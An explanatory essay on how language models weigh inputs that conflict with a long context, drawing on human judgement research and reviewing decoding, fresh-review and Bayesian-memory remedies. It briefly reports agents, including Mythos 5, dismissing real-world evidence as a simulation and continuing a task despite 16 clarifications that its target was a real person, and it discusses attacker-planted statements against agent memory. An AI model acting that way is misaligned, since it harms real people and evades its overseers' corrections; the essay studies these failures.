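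The formula also moves the estimate by a fixed share of the error, however large the error is. If the first thermometer showed 80 °C, the estimate would rise to 32 °C, whereas most people would conclude that the thermometer was broken. Rejecting or reinterpreting an input requires a further judgement about where it came from, which the formula leaves out. The formula can therefore describe a model that changes its estimate too little, but not an agent that agrees that a web page looks genuine and concludes that someone must have built a very good replica.

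An attention head resembles precision weighting in that it computes a weighted average. But its weights depend on how well pieces of text match, and text can match well without being reliable. Training could teach a model to reflect reliability in its keys or values, but the architecture doesn't ensure this.

Predictive coding fits the architecture even less well. A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, uses prediction errors during training, when the difference between its predicted next token and the real one changes its parameters. But while it reads a prompt, its parameters stay fixed and no error signal goes back to correct the states of earlier tokens. It may have learned to compute something like a prediction error in its layers, but nothing makes it keep revising an interpretation until the error is small.

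A transformer also has an advantage over a person in the tone experiment. The tone is gone within moments, so a person who misheard it can rely only on memory. A transformer can attend to the tokens of the conflicting input again at every later step, though it may still retrieve them poorly or draw the wrong conclusion.

### A rule from animal learning

The Rescorla–Wagner model, which two psychologists published in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals, also relies on prediction errors. An animal learns how strongly each cue, such as a light or a tone, predicts an outcome such as food. After each trial, the strength of cue *i* changes by

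$$\Delta V_i=\alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda-\sum_j V_j\Big)$$

where λ is the strength that the outcome can support, the sum is the combined prediction of all the cues present, and α and β set the speed of learning. Suppose a light already has a strength of 0.9, food supports 1, and the two speeds multiply to 0.2. A tone that now accompanies the light gains only 0.02 on its first trial, compared with 0.2 if it had come alone. The light has almost blocked the tone, because little remains to predict.

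Blocking limits what an animal learns about a cue that adds nothing new. A contradiction does add something new. If an animal's expectation of food after a light is 0.9 and the food fails to arrive, the error is −0.9, and the learning rule makes a large correction. A contradiction should therefore change the animal's expectation most, so blocking doesn't imply that an established context leaves a language model little affected by later text that conflicts with it.

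Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescorla-Wagner Steering of LLMs for Undesired Behaviors over Disproportionate Inappropriate Context*, adapted the Rescorla-Wagner model to describe how language models use contexts that mix relevant and inappropriate material. They found that language models strongly tended to incorporate whichever kind of information was less common in the context, so a small amount of inappropriate text could noticeably harm an answer. This is the opposite of underweighting the exception. It is also the opposite of what *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* reports, which is that models follow the more frequent evidence. The difference may arise because inappropriate material stands out by its content, while a changed date looks like any other date.

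The study compares the influence of two kinds of text without an ideal observer, so it can't show that a model should have ignored the minority text. Sometimes the single unusual passage is the important one, as in the office correspondence. Wang and colleagues used their adapted model to design fine-tuning that taught models to identify and ignore inappropriate text, which improved response quality by up to 39.8%.

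The equation is useful for describing how a passage's influence on a language model varies, but a good fit wouldn't show that language models learn as animals do. The original rule describes associations that change from trial to trial after each outcome. In a language model, a passage's influence can vary with its share of the context even though no outcome follows and no parameter changes.

### Misreadings that survive a correction

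Human readers also partly retain interpretations that the rest of a sentence rules out. Christianson and colleagues (2001) gave people garden-path sentences such as *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods* and asked whether the man had hunted the deer. People often said yes, although the sentence doesn't say what he hunted. They said yes less often when a comma or a different order of clauses prevented the misreading.

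Part of this could be sensible inference, since a man hunting near a deer may well be hunting that deer. The researchers therefore also used verbs such as *dress*. In *While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed*, the verb has no object, which means Anna dressed herself. People still often answered that Anna had dressed the baby. They had usually understood that the baby spat up, so they must have at least partly revised their reading without giving up their first conclusion.

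Van Gompel and colleagues (2006) looked for the same effect without asking people about the sentence. People read a garden-path sentence and then completed a new fragment, such as *When the doctor was visiting*. They supplied an object more often than after a version of the sentence with a comma, which suggests that the abandoned structure was still active. Ding's experiments on language models used similar logic and also found that the abandoned reading still had some influence.

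Keeping a mistaken first interpretation of a sentence is one of the closest matches between human and model behaviour, but the explanations differ. Some psychologists hold that people settle for a "good enough" interpretation and don't always finish repairing the first one. People in the usual experiment also answer from memory, because the sentence is no longer in view when the question appears. The model still has the full sentence in its context when it produces the next sentence. Ding traced much of the effect to stored states that the architecture cannot revise, whereas a person can, at least in principle, correct the first interpretation.

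A person who rereads a sentence might replace a faulty memory of it, but giving a language model a second copy of the sentence would leave the model's old states in place.

### Too little movement, or too much

Before psychologists became interested in overreaction, they mostly found that people revised their beliefs too little. Edwards described this conservatism in 1968 with an example about two bags of poker chips. One bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other has the opposite mixture. Someone picks a bag at random, draws twelve chips, replacing each one, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds for the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue one divides them by the same amount, so the final odds are

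$$\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{8-4}\approx 30$$

The correct probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 97%, but people typically answered between 70% and 80%. In log-odds, they moved only 25% to 41% as far as they should have. Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should have changed it.

People may update too little because they misjudge how much each chip tells them, because they understand single chips well enough but combine them badly, or because they avoid extreme numbers when they answer. Experiments on language models include examples that fit the first two explanations. In Filbry and colleagues' invented laboratory, Gemma-4-31B made about a sixth of the correct shift after a single measurement. The starting probabilities were equal and there was nothing else to combine, so the model must have misjudged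 the measurement or reported its belief badly. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, Llama 3.1 70B's first updates were about the right size and later ones were too small, which looks more like a failure to combine evidence.

Conservatism can't be a general account of language models, because many of them overreact to coin tosses and laboratory results. It isn't a general account of people either. Griffin and Tversky (1992) proposed that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, and too little to its weight, meaning how much of it there is or how credible it is. They told people that a spun coin would land on one side three times out of five, without saying which side, and gave them the results of some spins. The probability that the coin favours heads depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, so the correct answer was the same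 in all of these cases:

| Heads and tails | Share of heads | Correct probability | People's median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 and 2 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 and 6 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 and 14 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

People overreacted slightly to five heads in a row and strongly underreacted to the long series. The same pattern explains Edwards's result, since twelve chips is a fairly large sample and eight red out of twelve is an unremarkable proportion.

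Several models that answer without reasoning show a similar pattern. Llama-3.1-8B gave a summary of 8 coin tosses at least as much weight as a summary of 64, so it used the proportion and almost entirely ignored the number of tosses. The two small models that barely responded to a hint's accuracy also neglected the credibility of evidence. Griffin and Tversky's account of human judgement fits these models best because it can explain both underreaction and overreaction in the same model.

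The account predicts that the office assistant could give too much weight to a vivid claim in one late email and too little to a dry note from the building manager, even if the manager is the better source. No experiment described here separates how striking a correction sounds from how reliable its source is.

The mechanism again probably differs from the human one. Griffin and Tversky suggested that people first form an impression from the strength of the evidence and then adjust too little for its weight. Li and colleagues propose that language models look up the proportion but fail to use the total, although the models can use it when they write out the counts first.

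### Judging the same study by its result

Biased assimilation concerns how people evaluate evidence rather than how much it changes their minds. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. All of them read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. Students on both sides judged the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. Both sides also reported holding their original views more strongly after reading the evidence.

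Doubting a surprising study more than an expected one can be reasonable. If a thermometer shows 80 °C in an ordinary room, the reading is evidence against the thermometer. But two ideal observers who see the same studies would move in opposite directions only if they disagreed about something besides the death penalty, such as how to interpret the studies or which research methods work. The evidence that the students' views grew stronger also came from their own reports of how their attitudes had changed, which are less reliable than comparing their attitudes before and after.

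Mythos 5 called 79% of tool outputs real when it saw them alone but 1% during its run. This comparison resembles the study of students in that the evidence was the same and the starting beliefs differed, but it lacks the swap that makes that study convincing. Järviniemi and colleagues' analysis of invalid arguments and the rule conversations in DERELAB also lack this swap.

Researchers could make the missing comparison by giving two copies of an agent the same network check with opposite results. Each copy would rate the check's reliability before continuing. If the established context suggested to both copies that they were in a simulation, biased assimilation would appear as a lower rating from the copy whose result indicated the real internet. The agent's prior would justify a small difference, so the researchers would also need to calculate how much lower an ideal observer's rating would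 be.

The same design could help separate the effect of context from that of motive. In the 2026 incidents, believing it was in a simulation let the agent carry on with its task. A second version of the task could require the real internet, so that the agent would have to stop if it concluded it was in a simulation. An agent that mainly wants to continue would then doubt the checks that pointed to a simulation, whereas one that mainly protects its established reading of the situation would still doubt the checks that pointed to the real internet.

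## What restores the weight of a conflicting input

Developers who want the office assistant to act on the manager's email can intervene as the model chooses its words, have a separate copy of the model read the email, or change how the software stores what the model has learned. The experiments above also included writing out the counts, restating information, adjusting attention heads in a second run, reminding an agent of its limits and training it to accept failure. Any remedy that gives conflicting inputs more influence will also give more influence to those that are wrong or planted by an attacker.

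### Counting the whole context twice

LLaMA, a model from 2023, answered that Argentina had won two World Cups even after reading a document that listed three. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding for such cases. At every token, the model runs once with the document *c* and once without it, and the method combines the two logits for each candidate token *y*:

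$$(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y\mid c,x)-\alpha\,\text{logit}(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question plus the answer so far, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model gives odds of 20 to 1 for "two" over "three" without the document and 2 to 1 with it. The document reduces the odds tenfold, but "two" is still the more likely answer. Setting α to 1 applies the same reduction again, which makes "three" more likely by 5 to 1. In log-odds for "three", the calculation is 2 × (−0.69) − (−3.00) = 1.61, and *e*^1.61 is about 5.

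Shi and colleagues tested the method on passages in which a random name had replaced the right answer. LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the method. On the unedited passages, its accuracy also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%, but the accuracy of FLAN-T5 XXL, which had been trained on those questions, fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

In terms of Bayes' rule, setting α to 1 counts the document twice, which is correct only if the model gave it half the weight it should have. Gemma-4-31B made a sixth of the correct shift in the protein test, so it would have needed an α of 5. Gemma 3 12B shifted 2.58 times as far as it should have in response to opposing advice, so it would have needed an α of about −0.6, which weakens the input. Outside such experiments, nobody knows the right value. If the document about Argentina were false, the same correction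 would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

The subtraction can also harm answers that were already right. *Accept or Repair* (2026) reports that contrastive methods, which compare two predictions in this way, lowered scores on ordinary passages that already supported the model's first answer. With context-aware decoding, the loss was larger when the model had assigned the answer a high probability without the passage. The paper's own method keeps supported answers and corrects only the others.

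Unlikely words can also score too high, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. With α at 1, a word's score is its probability with the document, squared, divided by its probability without it. A word that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand when the document is added scores 1, while a word that rises from 50% to 60% scores only 0.72. Newer variants can still help on average. The one in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) scored 6.5 points higher than ordinary decoding across Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

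### Amplifying only the new input

Context-aware decoding would make the office checklist worse, because the bias towards 14 March comes from the context. Suppose the model has no preference between the two dates when it sees only the request. It favours 14 March by 60 to 1 after reading everything except the manager's sentence, and by 3 to 1 after reading everything. The manager's sentence greatly weakens the preference for 14 March but doesn't reverse it.

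| Method, with α = 1 | Second run leaves out | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | – | 3 to 1 for 14 March |
| Context-aware decoding | All forty pages | 9 to 1 for 14 March |
| Contrast on the new input | The manager's sentence | 6.7 to 1 for 21 March |

The last row uses a contrast derived here from Shi and colleagues' formula, which they did not test. It keeps the history *h* in both runs and removes only the new input *e*:

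$$(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y\mid h,e,x)-\alpha\,\text{logit}(y\mid h,x)$$

The history's effect now counts once and the new input's effect counts 1 + α times. This helps only if the input has moved the model in the right direction. If the assistant takes "the 21st" as the date of the inspection, the sentence barely changes the odds, and multiplying a shift near zero leaves it near zero. If an agent becomes more confident that it is in a simulation each time it sees a convincing web page, the extra weight would make it even more confident.

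The second run must also leave out any later text that repeats the input. In task-oriented dialogues, *TPBench* (2026) deleted the turn in which a user changed a request. Accuracy in one collection fell from 80% to 39%, and answers tended to revert to the old value. Also deleting every other turn that contained the answer lowered accuracy to 2%, while deleting similar but unrelated turns made almost no difference. A contrast that removed only the original turn would therefore have missed part of the update's influence.

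*From Awareness to Adherence* (Lee, Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports the closest test in conversation, using models that take speech as input. In MiMo-Audio, amplifying the whole history lowered the share of fully satisfactory replies from 26% to 21%. Amplifying only the earlier exchange that received the most attention, with the rest of the history still in context, raised it from 26% to 33%. Two other models also improved. The researchers chose their settings on the same benchmark they used to report results, so the gain for MiMo-Audio is probably overstated.

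The amplified exchanges contained information the model should have remembered, such as an allergy, and did not have to contradict the rest of the conversation. Choosing exchanges by attention would also miss a conflicting input that the model hardly attends to. *EMO* (2026) uses almost the same contrast on text, comparing the logits before and after each revision of the context. Its revisions follow feedback on the model's latest response, so it doesn't test a late correction against a long history either.

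In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) created a real conflict by putting a false description of an image into the conversation and then asking about the false detail. LLaVA-1.5 answered 71% of the questions correctly without the description and 15% with it. Visual contrastive decoding, which keeps the conversation in both runs but distorts the image in one, raised the 15% only to 17%. The formula predicts a weak effect if the model barely uses the image after reading the description. The effect may also be weak because the distorted image still provides some information in the second run.

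Zhong and colleagues did better with the reverse approach, which reduces the influence of the history. They blended the ordinary prediction with one made from the image and question alone:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y\mid v,h,x)+\alpha\,\text{logit}(y\mid v,x)$$

where *v* is the image. This is context-aware decoding with a negative α, applied to the conversation. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose to 33%. The cost was small on questions that could be answered only from the conversation, where accuracy fell from 93% to 92%, but another model, mPLUG-Owl2, dropped from 97% to 91%. Zhong and colleagues limited the damage by reducing α when the image made little difference to the answer.

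Neither method helped much in the longer dialogues of *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). By the fifth turn, after a history full of false claims, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 3.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 2.8% with visual contrastive decoding and 3.3% with blending. The fifth question was itself based on the false detail, so removing the history did not remove the falsehood. Qwen's accuracy rose to 47% on the sixth turn, which included an instruction to look closely at the image again, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 11% to 74%. The sixth question was also easier, which may explain some of the recovery, but the results show that the models could still use the image. In both studies the image came before the misleading text, whereas the manager's email came after the pages it contradicts.

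### Following a passage that is wrong

Researchers often test a method only on the kind of passage it is meant to handle. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods across 11 models on three kinds of passage: those that contained the right answer, those that contradicted it or the model's parametric knowledge, and those that were irrelevant. A model scored a point if it followed a relevant passage, or if it gave the same answer with an irrelevant passage as with no passage. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on questions answered from Wikipedia.

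| Method | Right answer in passage | Contradicting passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 81.4% | 59.9% | 43.8% |
| COIECD: contrast applied when it detects a conflict | 79.7% | 61.6% | 36.8% |
| ACD: contrast adjusted to the model's uncertainty | 80.1% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 71.6% | 64.9% | 42.0% |
| Separate instances that check relevance and faithfulness | 76.8% | 57.2% | 49.2% |

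The methods that made this model follow contradicting passages more often also made it more likely to be misled by irrelevant ones. Averaged over all the models, gains and losses nearly cancelled out on the two more realistic datasets. No method was best for every kind of passage.

A model also scores higher when it follows a falsehood. One dataset contains single-sentence false claims, for example that Barack Obama was born in France. When the researchers switched off attention heads that recall stored facts, Qwen2.5-7B followed these claims 96% of the time, up from 36%, and its rate of correct answers fell from 52% to 0.2%. A better prompt had almost the same effect, so more complex methods may succeed on this dataset partly because they make up for a poor default prompt.

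The benchmark is good evidence that strengthening the context has a downside, but its passages were all short and came one at a time, so it can't show what happens when one input contradicts a long history.

### Reading the input without the history

A separate instance can judge the manager's email without having read 39 pages about 14 March. In Anthropic's analysis, fresh copies of Mythos 5 called most of the tool outputs real, while the agent almost never did, so a fresh judge could have flagged the problem. But without the history, a fresh judge would also accept the form that reads "24", even if a hundred independent forms read "14".

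Bayes' rule could be used to combine both kinds of information. The fresh instance could estimate how much more probable each tool output is on the real internet than in a simulation, and the final judgement could then be calculated from those estimates and the history. Five independent outputs, each estimated at 4 to 1 in favour of the real internet, would be enough to overturn the earlier example's 98% belief in a plain simulation. The estimates would have to come from an instance that hasn't seen the agent's conclusion, because otherwise the calculation would count that conclusion twice.

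Published tests use simpler arrangements, and their results are mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) inserted 150 errors into a set of 30 code samples, documents and presentation scripts, then had a model look for them. Song combined the share of errors found and the share of reported errors that were real into one score.

| Review | Score |
|---|---|
| One review in the original session | 27.1% |
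| Second review in the original session | 21.7% |
| Review by a separate instance given some context | 23.8% |
| Review in a fresh session | 28.6% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review in the original session. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding a harmful second review. An earlier version of the paper reported a larger advantage, which came from the first of three runs. A fresh session might help more when a model has to judge evidence against its own conclusion, which is a different task from finding inserted errors.

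A fresh instance still has the same parametric knowledge. In Hagström and colleagues' tests, instances asked to judge relevance often rejected a passage because it contradicted that knowledge, despite instructions to ignore it. Rejecting such passages helps against planted falsehoods. When separate instances checked its work, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of correct answers after false claims rose from 42% to 86%. The same tendency would make an instance reject a true report of an event that happened after its training.

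Clearing the history also discards the record of what has already failed. *A-ProS* (2026) studied repeated attempts at programming problems and attributes the steady improvement across attempts to learning about the particular problem. Removing only the faulty part could preserve more of that record. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) hid the passages where a model had committed to an answer, which helped specifically when that answer was wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) uses feedback about a failure to find which earlier step to repair. This method needs some sign of failure, and an agent that is succeeding at the wrong task may never get one.

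A judge that doesn't see the history is easier to deceive in some ways, because a forged notice that contradicts everything the agent has verified may look ordinary by itself. Even a correct verdict might not change what the agent does, because the verdict enters the context as one more piece of text. Mythos 5, for example, continued after 16 clarifications that its target was a real person. If the verdict concerns possible harm, the surrounding software could pause the agent instead of leaving it to weigh the verdict.

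### Keeping beliefs outside the context

An agent can also store its beliefs in a separate memory. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) introduces one called Nous, which keeps a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as a person's employer. Nous updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule when it receives a new statement. If the statement has reliability *r*, Nous assigns it probability *r* when the stated value is true and divides the remaining 1 − *r* among the alternatives.

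Singh tested this on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people. On 385 questions from three conversations, a language model judged 69.6% of the answers correct with Bayesian updating and 72.5% when the memory simply kept the latest value. On a stricter score based on matching words, Bayesian updating got 36.8 and keeping the latest value got 36.3. Replacing the Bayesian calculation with the latest value therefore did no measurable harm.

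LoCoMo could hardly have shown a benefit, because most of its questions concern facts that someone states once or later updates. For these, the latest statement is usually right. Nous also gave every statement the same reliability, so it could not favour one source over another. Suppose it assigns a probability of 95% to 14 March and 5% to 21 March, and a new statement with 99% reliability gives the 21st. The likelihood ratio is 99, which makes the 21st the favourite by about 5 to 1, so a single statement overturns the belief, just as keeping the latest value would. With a reliability of 60%, the ratio is only 1.5 and 14 March stays ahead by almost 13 to 1.

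Singh then had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, so that "confirmed" counted more than "I think". The memory was tested on 60 invented scenarios with conflicting statements. The table shows how often each method gave the current value.

| Scenario | Latest value | Most frequent value | Language model reading every statement | Bayesian, with reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
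| Stable value with false statements | 42% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Reliable and unreliable statements conflict | 25% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Value changes once, without false statements | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Value changed only recently | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Truth hedged, falsehood stated confidently | 42% | 50% | 17% | 0% |

Singh built the scenarios in the first four rows so that confidence indicates accuracy. Those rows are good evidence that the calculation works under that condition, but they don't show how often confidence indicates accuracy in real conversation. The last row shows the harm when it doesn't.

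An attacker can choose confident wording. The planted statement "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" received an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore capped each statement's reliability by its source. In a simulation, 50 false statements from a channel with a cap of 0.2 failed to overturn a belief based on four trusted ones, while a rule that keeps the latest value failed after a single false statement.

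The protection depends on how low reliability is capped. With two possible values, a reliability of 0.5 gives a likelihood ratio of one, so repeating the claim has no effect. At 0.6, each copy multiplies the odds by 1.5, and 50 copies multiply them by more than 600 million because Nous treats copies as independent. The defence also failed when a trusted tool passed on the attacker's claim, unless the memory traced the claim to its original source. Singh describes this tracing but leaves a full implementation to later work.

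True corrections can also arrive through a distrusted channel. When Singh sent them through a channel with reliability capped at 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios. In the 2026 security exercises, the false statement that there was no internet access came from the operator's prompt, normally the most trusted source, while the evidence against it came from web pages and tool outputs. A memory that capped reliability by source could have kept the agents from correcting their mistaken belief.
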